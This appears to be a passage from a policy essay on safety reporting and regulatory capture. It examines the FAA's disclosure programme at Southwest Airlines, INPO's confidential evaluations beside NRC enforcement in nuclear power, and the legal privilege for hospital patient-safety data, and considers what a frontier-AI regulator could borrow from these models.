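The disclosure programme did bring the violation to light, but the FAA mishandled the report. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), FAA inspectors had not reviewed Southwest's system for complying with such orders since 1999 and had not completed 21 key inspections in at least five years. Without the programme's protection, Southwest might have caught up on the checks and told nobody.

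An airline gains most by disclosing a violation that the regulator has already found, because it avoids the fine and the regulator learns nothing new. The programme's rules forbade this. But in 2005 the manager of the FAA office that oversaw Southwest complained that the principal inspector had let the airline self-disclose a violation that another inspector had already found. A review found one questionable disclosure but no systemic problem, and no action followed. From May 2008 the FAA required an office manager to approve each disclosure and a senior airline official to sign it. The rule itself did not change, but someone else now had a chance to notice when an inspector ignored it.

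An airline can also disclose a violation without fixing its cause. Southwest's fix for the missed fuselage checks was to counsel its staff on reviewing FAA orders properly and to add one employee. The principal inspector accepted this in April 2007. In its follow-up audit, Southwest blamed individual human error and declared the fix effective. The table lists the missed inspections that Southwest disclosed under the FAA's safety orders from December 2006 to March 2008.

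| Date of disclosure | What Southwest had failed to inspect | Aircraft | FAA's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | Cargo door frames | 1 | Accepted |
| January 2007 | Window frames and upper fuselage | 1 | Accepted |
| March 2007 | Fuselage skin | 46 | Accepted |
| 21 February 2008 | Cargo door frames | 27 | Accepted |
| 22 February 2008 | Whole aircraft, for corrosion | 1 | Accepted |
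| 22 February 2008 | Fuselage skin | 3 | Rejected |
| 12 March 2008 | Window frames and upper fuselage | 38 | Rejected |
| 20 March 2008 | Fuselage skin | 1 | Undecided at the time of the hearing |

Two of the faults appeared first on one aircraft and then, more than a year later, on dozens. The 38 aircraft in March 2008, however, had made only seven flights in total while overdue. Southwest found the last aircraft on the list because Scovel's office asked it to check its earlier figures. The FAA agreed that inspectors would check that a fix addressed the underlying cause and would consider earlier disclosures under the same regulation. The EPA's Audit Policy had excluded repeat violations altogether, which leaves inspectors less room for leniency.

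The relationship also depended on very few people. The Southwest manager who ran both its disclosures and its compliance with FAA orders had been an FAA inspector until 2006, reporting to the same principal inspector, and had changed jobs within two weeks. The FAA then required managers to approve the closing of each disclosure as well as its acceptance. It also wrote a rule, in force from 2011, that bars former inspectors for two years from representing an airline they used to inspect. A regulator of frontier AI would find such a rule harder to accept, because it would probably recruit many of its experts from a handful of developers and lose them to the same companies.

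Scovel's office wanted the FAA to rotate its supervisory inspectors too. The FAA refused, saying that regularly relocating families was impractical and that rotating principal inspectors alone would cost $12 million a year. The case for rotation was strong, because how the FAA treated an airline depended heavily on who oversaw it. An independent review ordered by the transportation secretary found a "remarkable degree of variation in regulatory ideologies" among field staff, according to NATA's *Independent Report Released On FAA's Approach To Safety* (2008).

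Finally, nobody outside the local office was looking at the data, and FAA headquarters did not know that the inspections were overdue. The local office did not get the tail numbers of the reported aircraft until November 2007, so for eight months it could not check whether Southwest had reported them all. The FAA responded by reporting overdue inspections to senior managers every month and regularly auditing its oversight of airlines. These changes helped headquarters but not the public, because the FAA withholds the disclosures under Part 193.

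Scovel's office also called for an independent body, reporting to the head of the agency, to investigate safety concerns raised by FAA employees. The FAA instead offered a new internal reporting system, and his office called that unacceptable. In 2012, Congress passed a law ordering the FAA to set up an independent office.

### The Compliance Program

Sabatini said in June 2008 that the affair had put the future of voluntary reporting at risk, Defense Daily reported. The programmes survived. Scovel himself had told the committee that he did not want the FAA to go back to relying mainly on fines, and in 2015 the agency moved further away from them.

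Under the policy now called the Compliance Program, an inspector who finds a violation can respond with counselling, training or a change of procedure if the pilot or airline is willing and able to comply. The FAA keeps legal enforcement for cases such as intentional or reckless conduct, unacceptable risks and failure to complete a promised correction. This is close to the threshold Marx wanted. But the policy covers violations the FAA finds as well as those firms disclose, so it could weaken the incentive to disclose, because an airline that expects counselling either way gains nothing by coming forward.

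Congress asked its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to examine the policy. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2020) reports that the FAA office overseeing airlines and pilots closed 4,998 enforcement actions in 2012 and 881 in 2019. Most of the agency-wide decline was in warning letters and other administrative actions, which fell from over 6,000 a year to under 2,000. Fines and suspensions fell only slightly, so the totals overstate how much the FAA reduced punishment.

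GAO also found that the FAA had not done an agency-wide evaluation of the programme's effect on safety and had no plans to do one. Three of its eight offices had started their own evaluations, two intended to, and three did not intend to. Officials at five of seven field offices thought compliance had improved, and 8 of 13 industry organisations thought the programme was working. The industry's opinion is weak evidence, because firms that face fewer fines are likely to approve of the programme.

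A more persuasive example came from an airline that reported many cases in which mechanics had installed the wrong parts. An FAA team found that one cause was an overcomplicated parts catalogue. The airline has since reported fewer such errors and shared the solution with others, as Deming hoped would happen in a workplace without fear.

GAO (2004) urged the FAA to evaluate its enforcement four years before the Southwest hearing. The FAA eventually began annual assessments of the Compliance Program, and GAO closed its last recommendation after seeing the evidence in May 2025. The assessments check, among other things, whether firms correct the violations found, and the FAA reports the results internally. They may help the agency manage the programme, but outsiders still cannot tell from them whether the programme has made flying safer.

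### Southwest again

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines' Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020) describes the same misuse of the disclosure programme ten years after the hearing. In January 2018 the FAA learned that Southwest was often giving pilots wrong figures for the weight and balance of their aircraft, which affect handling at take-off and landing. Southwest filed a disclosure in February, but the FAA had already opened an investigation because of a rise in pilots' reports. Inspectors then accepted further disclosures while the errors continued, and let the airline combine repeated events in a single report.

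FAA regulations require the weight figures to be accurate but do not define "accurate". Southwest submitted an analysis concluding that errors below 1,500 pounds did not affect safety. The FAA did not accept this as a definition, but it used 1,500 pounds as the threshold for disclosures. From March 2018 to July 2019 there were more than 4,000 errors of at least 300 pounds, the largest nearly 7,000 pounds. The monthly total was falling, but errors were still occurring when the FAA closed its investigation without enforcement.

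The extra signatures introduced in 2008 could not have prevented this, because senior FAA managers knew about the errors. The principal inspector defended the arrangement by citing Southwest's own assessment that the risk was low, and by saying that the arrangement reduced his office's paperwork.

Southwest had also bought 88 used aircraft, mostly from foreign airlines. People the FAA had authorised to certify aircraft on its behalf approved 71 of them on the same day the repair station inspected them, relying on summaries the airline supplied. By October 2019 Southwest had thoroughly inspected 39, and 24 of those had repairs that were undocumented, improper or impossible to verify. The FAA let Southwest keep flying the rest while they awaited inspection.

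The FAA accepted all 11 of the inspector general's recommendations and had already replaced the local office's leadership in 2019. Still, the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *FAA Rushed Oversight of Accidents Caused by Pilot Error* (2022) records that an FAA investigation found that safety reports on major incidents at Southwest were inadequate.

GAO cites an audit that found a similar problem at another airline, Allegiant Air. Its maintenance contractor failed to carry out required inspections for 20 months, although FAA inspectors had responded with compliance actions. The FAA's own guidance called for tougher action by then, but the agency did not take it.

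### Capture, and a third party at the table

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. The economist George Stigler gave the theory its best-known form in 1971. An industry has a lot to gain from its regulator's decisions and organises to influence them, but each member of the public has too little at stake to do the same. Southwest employed a manager to deal with the FAA, while its 6 million passengers did not know about the problem and so could not complain.

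Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. In 2003 the FAA announced a Customer Service Initiative that defined its customers as the people and companies who asked it for certificates and other services, which in practice meant airlines and repair stations. Scovel's office concluded that the initiative had done pervasive, if unintended, harm to oversight. The principal inspector said that he was protecting the FAA, which fits the theory of capture less well. But a regulator that has vouched for an airline will be embarrassed by the airline's failures, so a wish to protect the FAA is hard to separate from a wish to protect the airline.

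In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that capture and useful cooperation both arise when the same people deal with each other for years and the inspector has the discretion to forgive. Rotating inspectors or taking away their discretion would make both harder. This is a better argument against rotation than the FAA's point about moving costs.

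Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving a third party, such as a trade union or a consumer group, all the information the regulator has, a seat in the negotiations and the same right to take the firm to court. An inspector tempted to let a violation pass would know that somebody else could see it and act. ASAP does part of this by giving the union a seat on its committee, but the disclosure programme had nobody in that position. A mechanics' union with a list of the 46 aircraft could have noticed within a day that they were still flying. The two inspectors who objected took a year to get the same result.

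The third party might also be captured, or might use what it learns for other purposes, as a union could in a pay dispute. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting rival groups compete for the role to guard against capture. The right to sue is harder to defend in a programme that depends on voluntary reports. If a consumer group could sue Southwest over its disclosures, Southwest's lawyers would advise it to disclose less. A legislature could give the third party the information and a seat at the negotiating table without the right to sue. The third party would then have to persuade the regulator, or go to Congress as the inspectors did.

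Punitive regulators can be captured too, so the Southwest case doesn't show that the FAA should have kept to fines. Stigler was mostly concerned with regulators that were strict in ways the industry liked. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a new major airline start since 1938.

Ordinary enforcement at Southwest's FAA office was no better than the disclosure programme. In December 2005 a reviewer found that the principal inspector had issued five mild letters where he should have started enforcement. Such letters did not require the airline to correct anything, and the FAA did not track whether it had. The office manager also found that the principal inspector had let Southwest change its maintenance programme without FAA approval for at least two years. An inspector can protect an airline by not opening a case, which leaves little for anyone else to find.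 Southwest's March 2007 disclosure, by contrast, gave investigators a dated statement that the violation had stopped, which they could compare with the aircraft's later flights.

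## Nuclear power: INPO's confidential evaluations beside the NRC's public enforcement

At Southwest, one FAA inspector both accepted the airline's disclosures and decided whether to start enforcement. In American nuclear power, two organisations divide these jobs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses reactors, inspects them, publishes what it finds and fines companies that break its rules. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body funded by the power companies, evaluates the same reactors confidentially and has no legal authority over them.

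The arrangement followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. A presidential commission called for strict federal standards but also wanted the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", and nuclear companies founded INPO that December. The NRC requires plants to comply with its rules, while INPO wants them to match the best plants. Michael King, a senior NRC official, said at the agency's 2026 conference that INPO had sometimes noticed a plant's performance declining while the plant still met every requirement (transcript, NRC, *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety*, 2026).

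### One evaluation from start to finish

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill described INPO's methods in January 2011, when it recommended a similar body for offshore drilling. At that time, 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO evaluated each site every two years.

An evaluation took five to six weeks. A team of about 20 spent the first two weeks studying data the plant had sent, and the next two at the plant. They watched operators and maintenance crews, ran control-room staff through simulator exercises and, where possible, observed the reactor starting up or shutting down. They then spent a week writing the report, and perhaps another going through it with INPO's president. About a third of the team were permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan from power companies for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other companies' plants for that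 one evaluation, so a shift supervisor might have to explain a shortcut to someone who did the same job elsewhere.

The plant had to answer each criticism in writing, and the next team checked whether it had done what it promised. INPO removed the plant's name and passed on useful lessons to the other plants. It also gave the plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5.

Every November, INPO's president showed the 26 chief executives every site's grade in a private room. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes the session as a forced ranking from best to worst.

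| Grade | Share of sites around 2010 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40% | INPO congratulated the site in front of everyone at the conference dinner |
| 2 | 40–50% | The other chief executives saw the grade |
| 3 or 4 | 10–15% | The chief executive of a site graded 4 had to explain it on the spot |
| 5 | None since the late 1980s | The plant shut down |

### Private, with consequences

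A confidential grade still serves to hold a chief executive accountable if it can embarrass him in front of his peers. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Jim von Suskil, an executive at the power company NRG, said that the chief executives challenged one another about their results and their plans to improve them.

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) gives the best-known account of why nuclear companies take part in INPO's evaluations. Before Three Mile Island, the companies had operated independently. They learned from the accident that the public would judge all of them by the worst, so each had reason to care how the others ran their plants.

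Nuclear operators were also tied together financially. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the damaged plant's own liability insurance covers, the other reactor operators have to contribute. The commentator Devanney argues that this made the companies one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that insures plants against damage on site, sends staff to INPO's office to look at the ratings and charges the top-rated sites less. It also requires a company that leaves INPO to show how it will replace INPO's oversight, though as of 2011 none had left.

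From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the owner's response and sent more inspectors and a series of letters, but these had little effect until the NRC ordered the plant to shut in 1987. The owner drew up a recovery plan, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The National Commission presents this as an example of how INPO acquired its power. It shows at least as well why INPO needs the NRC, because more than two years of private pressure had not fixed the plant.

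Deming would expect people in such a system to inflate their figures. INPO's grades are harder to inflate than most because the plant does not produce them. Twenty visitors, many of whom do the same work at their own plants, spend two weeks looking for faults, so the number found depends largely on them. A low grade also brings help, since other companies may lend staff to the plant. The equipment and performance data that plants send to INPO are easier to distort because each plant compiles its own.

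It is hard to tell how well this system works because outsiders cannot compare INPO's unpublished grades with later accidents or shutdowns. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modelled INPO's effect and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. However, those gains may also reflect the NRC's tighter rules after Three Mile Island and companies' commercial reasons to keep reactors running. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants without enough rigour or scepticism, and has questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

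### What NRC staff may read

NRC inspectors work full-time at every plant, so the two organisations had to agree on how those inspectors could use INPO's reports. Until 1990 the NRC largely let inspectors decide whether to read them. That April, a House subcommittee complained that the agency had not reviewed some INPO reports on the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire before granting it a full-power licence. The NRC replied that plants had to report serious problems anyway, but in August it required inspectors to read the reports.

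GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) sets out the resulting rules. The senior inspector at a plant must read each evaluation promptly and record having read it. The inspector must also check that it broadly agrees with the NRC's own findings and that the plant has reported every significant safety issue in it. Inspectors may not take the report away, copy it or use it as a basis for regulatory action. If the report raises a question that could substantially affect safety in the short term, the NRC may ask the company how it is responding.

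The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with INPO kept this approach. INPO expects companies to show the reports to inspectors on site, and lets NRC managers read them at its Atlanta office. NRC staff may watch an evaluation if the plant agrees, though not normally in the region where they work. The NRC pursues a problem that INPO has found only if it is a significant safety matter and the agency has no other reasonable way to do its job. If an evaluation leads a company to identify a violation, the NRC applies its usual policy for violations that companies find themselves, which is generally more lenient.

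These terms give a company only limited protection. The agreement is not legally binding, and the NRC may depart from it. INPO tells the NRC when it finds serious problems at a plant. Companies must also report significant events directly to the NRC, which makes those reports public. The confidentiality therefore covers INPO's judgement of how well a company runs its plant, but not the basic facts of what went wrong there.

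INPO told GAO that distributing its reports more widely would make plant staff less candid and companies more defensive, and that companies would then aim to meet requirements instead of striving for excellence. INPO had an interest in saying so, and nobody has tested the claim by publishing some plants' reports and not others'. But the chief executives already see the grades, so if INPO is right, managers must fear the public, the courts and the regulator much more than their peers.

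This secrecy can leave the public uninformed about safety problems. When the NRC learns of a fault that other plants may share, it normally sends them a public notice. In about 12 cases over two years, it decided against one because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One case concerned badly adjusted relief valves at three plants, which could disable a safety system. Companies with such valves knew of the danger, but people living near their plants might not. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had sent.

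### Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC

The reports that INPO sends the industry after an event became the subject of a long lawsuit. INPO had shared them with the NRC since 1982 on condition that the agency not release them without INPO's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, which campaigned on nuclear safety, requested copies under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, citing the act's exemption for confidential commercial information.

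Under a 1974 precedent, the exemption applied if disclosure would probably impair the government's ability to get such information in future, or would cause the supplier substantial competitive harm. A district court twice ruled for the NRC, and appeal judges twice reversed it, as the Justice Department's *Significant New Decisions* (1991) records. The full appeal court, the D.C. Circuit, then reheard the case and ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992). It kept the old test for information that the government requires, but held that information supplied voluntarily is confidential if the supplier would not customarily make it public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the next year, wrote the dissent. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in March 1993.

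The ruling gave companies a reason to prefer voluntary reporting, and an agency could agree to it. If the NRC had the power to demand a type of report but invited companies to volunteer it instead, the public would find it harder to obtain. The majority replied to this objection that nothing in the act requires an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public.

The distinction between voluntary and required information matters less now. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about supermarkets' food-stamp sales, the Supreme Court held that information can be confidential even if its release would not cause substantial competitive harm. Information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. So a company can often keep a compulsory report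 from the public too, unless another law requires its release. Under a 2016 amendment, however, an agency may withhold a document covered by an exemption only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects.

NRC staff told GAO that they would release any report in their possession if the law required it. Having inspectors read INPO's evaluations without keeping copies therefore has the advantage that campaigners cannot get them from the agency.

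### Public indicators and the shutdown button

The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000, is public. Each quarter, companies submit figures on measures such as emergency shutdowns, the availability of safety systems and leaks of reactor coolant. The NRC publishes each figure with a rating of green, white, yellow or red, and also colour-codes its inspectors' findings. Plants with worse ratings get more inspections and, in the worst cases, are ordered to shut down.

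The count of unplanned emergency shutdowns, known as scrams, caused the most argument. An automatic system shuts the reactor down when certain readings pass a limit, but an operator can also do it by hand, and the NRC counts both. The indicator is green up to 3 scrams per 7,000 hours of operation. A reactor that has run for 8,000 hours in the past year with three scrams has a rate of 2.6. A fourth would raise the rate to 3.5 and turn the indicator white. An operator who sees a worrying reading that week therefore has a reason to wait a few minutes to see whether it settles instead of shutting the reactor down.

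Industry representatives raised this objection when the system began. It was reasonable, but the indicator is only a small part of an operator's reasons to hesitate. Jeff Place of INPO told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple scram costs about $10 million. A company that lets its operators worry about that money has a problem whatever the NRC counts. Excluding manual scrams would also have given operators an incentive to press the button just before the automatic system acted, to keep the event out of the figures. The NRC considered alternatives but kept both manual and automatic scrams in the count.

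In 2007 the NRC did replace a companion indicator, which had counted scrams in which the plant lost its normal means of removing heat. The new one counts scrams with complications. For each scram at the most common type of American reactor, the company answers a short list of questions, such as whether the control rods went in fully, whether the turbine stopped and whether the normal water supply remained available. A scram counts only if something went wrong afterwards, so the indicator penalises faulty equipment and preparation more than the decision to shut down.

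Another indicator has the same kind of flaw. It counts unplanned power changes of more than 20 per cent, but treats a change as planned if the operator reduces power at least 72 hours after finding the problem. An operator who finds a minor fault on Monday could keep the count down by waiting until Thursday to reduce power. The delay may be safe, and may even allow better preparation, but the rule would reward it even if it were unsafe.

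INPO and its international counterpart collect similar figures from the same plants. Under its agreement with INPO, the NRC may publish the industry-wide results and each plant's radiation exposure, but must treat the other plant-by-plant figures as INPO's property. The NRC must also check a figure with the plant before basing a decision about the plant on that figure.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining, less than half an inch thick and not designed to hold the pressure by itself, kept the coolant in. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant fast, though emergency systems might have coped.

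The plant's public indicators were green. One of them measured coolant leakage, but the leak was too small to exceed the indicator's limit. The corrosion had gone on for at least four years. INPO evaluated every plant every year or two, so its teams must have visited during that time, but the corrosion was still not discovered.

The signs were in the plant's own records. Staff had photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid in 2000. Filters in the air monitors, which normally lasted about a month, were clogging with rust every few days. Staff treated each problem as a nuisance to manage. In the terms of the earlier model, the detection rate was fairly high. Staff recorded much of what they saw, as BP's staff did with the leaks at Texas City, but nobody worked out what the deposits meant.

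The NRC then came close to catching the problem at Davis-Besse. After other plants found cracked nozzles, the agency asked operators in August 2001 for details of their inspections, and wanted the plants at highest risk checked by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, asked to wait for its next refuelling shutdown. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant, but they accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002. The agency's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the decision. That is close to what capture theory would predict, although the NRC had no disclosure programme to protect.

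FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about how thoroughly it had inspected the lid. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million in 2005, and the next year the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. Juries convicted two former employees of concealing information from the NRC. Even Marx would punish such deception, and a non-punitive channel that protected false statements would have been worse than having no channel.

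GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have identified the corrosion at Davis-Besse but had inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant. The NRC had a similar experience there in the mid-1980s, when equipment failures and operator errors disabled the feedwater system less than a year after a special NRC team had inspected how the plant was managed. According to GAO, the agency then replaced its management inspections with inspections of the hardware. Two decades of private evaluation and public indicators had not removed the need to inspect the reactor's lid directly.

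### Fewer inspections in 2025 and 2026

In March 2026 the NRC voted to scale back its Reactor Oversight Process. Together with changes made in 2025 and others proposed for security inspections, this cuts routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Each plant will keep two inspectors, but inspectors will do some checks remotely, and a single engineering inspection every three years will replace several. The revised inspection manual took effect on 1 July. The agency was responding to the 2024 ADVANCE Act and an executive order from President Trump, and it cited 25 years of improving performance.

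Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, has also defended the reductions by pointing to the industry's own oversight. He told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO's chief executive, Robert Willard, told the 2026 conference that INPO now monitors plants continuously instead of assessing them every couple of years, and that it is much more open with the NRC than it was 13 years ago.

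The agency has relied on INPO in this way before. In 1982 it cut its special inspections of plant management from ten the year before to between three and six a year, because INPO was doing similar evaluations. The cut may have been sensible, and NRC staff thought INPO's evaluations were more thorough, but those evaluations do not help people who cannot read them. GAO and public interest groups, which the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) counts among the outside checks on the NRC and the industry, will have less public material to work with.

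The NRC also says that its new way of judging significance will lead to fewer documented findings of very low safety significance. The count will therefore fall even if the plants do not change, this time because the regulator, rather than the firm, has reduced the share of problems that gets recorded.

INPO may also lose some of its reach. Membership is voluntary, and Camacho found that several start-ups developing new reactors were reluctant to join. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, and another, Oklo, hoped to. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. These companies have never been through an accident that damaged the whole industry, and most have never run a plant.

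### What an AI industry has and lacks

AI developers share some of the risk that brought the power companies together, since a serious enough accident at one developer could bring public anger and strict laws on all of them. But in 1979 most American power companies had their own territories and did not compete for customers. If one AI developer has an embarrassing incident, its customers can move to a rival within days, so the rival may gain from it. AI developers therefore share less reputational risk than the power companies did, at least until an accident is bad enough to frighten people away from the whole technology.

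AI's lack of a public regulator matters more. Unlike nuclear plant operators, frontier AI developers in the United States need no federal licence to operate. At Peach Bottom, INPO's criticism had force because the NRC could shut the plant down. AI also has no equivalent of the mutual insurer that charges more for a poor rating, or of the law that makes every operator help pay for one operator's accident. A legislature could create either, and insurance would give private ratings some consequences without publishing them.

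Good practice would also be harder to define for AI. INPO compares reactors of a few known designs on fixed sites. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and collects the objections to the comparison. These are that AI is general-purpose, digital, hard to detect and quick to change, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly for showing which nuclear arrangements would not transfer. An evaluation every two years would be one of them, since a developer may replace its main model several times in between.

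Money would be less of an obstacle, because leading AI developers could easily fund an organization like INPO, which had about 400 staff and a budget of $99 million in 2010. INPO matched industry salaries, which government agencies often cannot do. Developers would worry much more about whom the organization employed, because visiting staff on loan from a rival would see how a company trains its models. The head of the American offshore drilling regulator raised the same concern about a similar organization for the oil industry, and oil executives wanted assurance that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims.

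Finally, INPO can remove a plant's name from a lesson and send it to dozens of other plants without revealing much about its source. A peer-review body for AI might have only half a dozen members, so its designers would have to assume that every member will know whose failure it is reading about, even with the name removed.

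## Patient safety data in medicine: a statutory privilege and its limits in court

INPO's evaluations stay private largely because the nuclear regulator has made a non-binding agreement not to copy them. American hospitals have firmer protection under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital that analyses its own mistakes and sends the analysis to an outside body can refuse to show it to an injured patient's lawyer, a journalist or a regulator. Courts have disagreed for more than a decade about which documents the Act covers.

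Congress was responding to *To Err Is Human*, an Institute of Medicine report that estimated medical errors killed up to 98,000 Americans a year and blamed most errors on faulty systems rather than reckless people. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell*, an early ruling on the Act, Justice Scott (2014) explains why hospitals were not learning from these errors. Malpractice suits dealt only with negligence that had caused harm, nobody had a way to evaluate near misses, and hospitals had little reason to share an analysis that might be used against them in court.

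### How a document becomes privileged

To get the protection, a hospital must work with a patient safety organisation (PSO) on the federal health department's approved list. A PSO's main activity must be improving patient safety. It must have contracts with more than one provider and may not be a health insurer. The hospital sets up a "patient safety evaluation system", typically a database, where staff enter reports and analyses. The hospital forwards these to the PSO, which looks for patterns and sends back advice.

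The Act protects "patient safety work product". Under the U.S. Code, this mainly means reports, analyses and statements that could improve care and that a hospital prepares for a PSO and then reports to it. It also covers whatever the PSO develops itself. It does not include the patient's medical record, billing and discharge information, other original records, or anything the hospital collects or keeps separately from its safety system. Sending the PSO a copy of such a record does not make it privileged.

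Nobody can obtain work product by subpoena, pretrial document request or freedom-of-information request. Courts and disciplinary bodies may not admit it as evidence, and state law cannot override these rules. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses it in a form that identifies the provider risks a fine of up to $10,000 for each act. The Act combines an evidentiary privilege with a public-records exemption, and it gives the regulator less access than the airlines' ASAP committees or INPO's agreement with the NRC do.

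The privilege has few exceptions. A criminal court may use work product if a judge first reads it in private and finds that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. A hospital may disclose work product if every provider it identifies agrees. It may also send work product to its accreditor, or to the Food and Drug Administration if it concerns a product the agency regulates, and the document stays privileged after either disclosure. There is no exception for an injured patient, however badly she needs the document, and none for recklessness that falls short of a crime, although Marx would have left reckless conduct open to punishment.

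Staff get less protection than their employer. A hospital may not dismiss a nurse or deny her a promotion because she reported an error in good faith, but this protection does not stop the hospital from disciplining her for the error itself. The federal rule that implements the Act lets a hospital use its work product internally for any purpose, including discipline. A nurse who fears her manager more than a lawsuit gains little from the privilege, so whether she reports will depend on the hospital's policy.

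### One medication error

Suppose a doctor at a Kentucky hospital orders 5 units of insulin for a patient and writes the dose as "5U". The nurse reads the U as a zero and gives 50 units. An hour later a colleague finds the patient unconscious. The patient recovers after two days in intensive care, remembers nothing, and sues. The hospital holds several documents about what happened.

| Document | Does the Act's privilege cover it? |
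|---|---|
| The chart showing the dose, and the notes on his treatment | No, because they are part of his medical record |
| The incident form the nurse fills in before her shift ends | No, because a Kentucky regulation requires hospitals to track incidents and names medication errors |
| The colleague's written account for the hospital's claims department | No, because she did not write it for the PSO |
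| The same account, if she wrote it only for the PSO | Yes |
| The root cause analysis, which the hospital prepares for the PSO and sends to it | Yes, including the facts in it |
| The PSO's advice, based on similar errors at other hospitals | Yes |

The patient's lawyer can also question both nurses under oath, because the privilege covers the colleague's report to the PSO but not what she remembers. He will probably find out who gave the wrong dose and how large it was. He will find it harder to show that the hospital had noticed other nurses misreading the same abbreviation and had put off banning it. He could ask for the earlier incident forms, but the analysis that connected them would stay private. The privilege therefore hides more about the faults in the system than about the nurse's slip, although the Institute of Medicine thought that such faults caused most errors.

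### Records that the state also requires

Most of the litigation concerns documents like the incident form. *Tibbs* began after Luvetta Goff died from complications of elective spine surgery at the University of Kentucky Hospital. A surgical nurse had filed a report in the hospital's safety system that day, and Goff's estate asked for it. Kentucky's appeal court ruled that the Act protected only "self-examining analysis". In 2014 the state supreme court found this too narrow, since the Act can also cover the data behind an analysis. But it held that the nurse's report was not privileged, even though it was stored in the safety system, because Kentucky required hospitals to keep incident investigation reports.

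The federal government took a similar view in May 2016, when guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services, *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016), warned that some providers seemed to be misusing the Act in two ways. Some used the safety system as the only place to keep records that regulators required, then claimed that the records were privileged. Others put a copy in the system, destroyed the original and refused to disclose the copy. Under the guidance, the original is never privileged, wherever the provider keeps it, and a copy loses its protection if the original disappears while the provider is still required to keep it.

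HHS advised hospitals to keep required records in one place and voluntary analysis in another. A hospital that is unsure whether a state will want a document can hold it in the safety system and remove it if it has not yet been sent to the PSO, but removal ends the privilege. HHS also quoted the Institute of Medicine's view that learning and accountability can "prove difficult to satisfy simultaneously". Medical Economics reported that organisations representing providers disagreed about how to read the guidance.

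Later that year, Kentucky's supreme court gave hospitals more protection. In *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse* (2016), a man whose wife had died after keyhole surgery asked for every incident report and root cause analysis. The court set aside the order to hand them over. It held that a hospital could keep state-required information in its safety system as long as it also met its obligations to the state. A judge would review the information in the system only if the hospital had not met those obligations, and would then separate what state reports usually contain from the rest.

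Florida went furthest in limiting the privilege. In 2004 its voters approved Amendment 7 to the state constitution, which gives patients access to hospitals' records of "any adverse medical incident", a term that includes near misses. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida*, the family of an injured patient sought reports that the hospital had kept in its safety system, and Florida's supreme court ruled for the family in January 2017. According to Justia's summary of the decision, *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017), a hospital cannot shield documents by choosing where to put them. A report created both for the PSO and to satisfy state law was not privileged.

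Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida (2017) asked the US Supreme Court whether a state could override Congress's definition in this way, and the court declined to hear the case that October. Either rule would leave a loophole. A hospital could hide records that the state demands if the privilege depended only on where the hospital filed them, and a state could abolish the privilege by demanding every record if its demands took precedence.

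### Rulings since 2022

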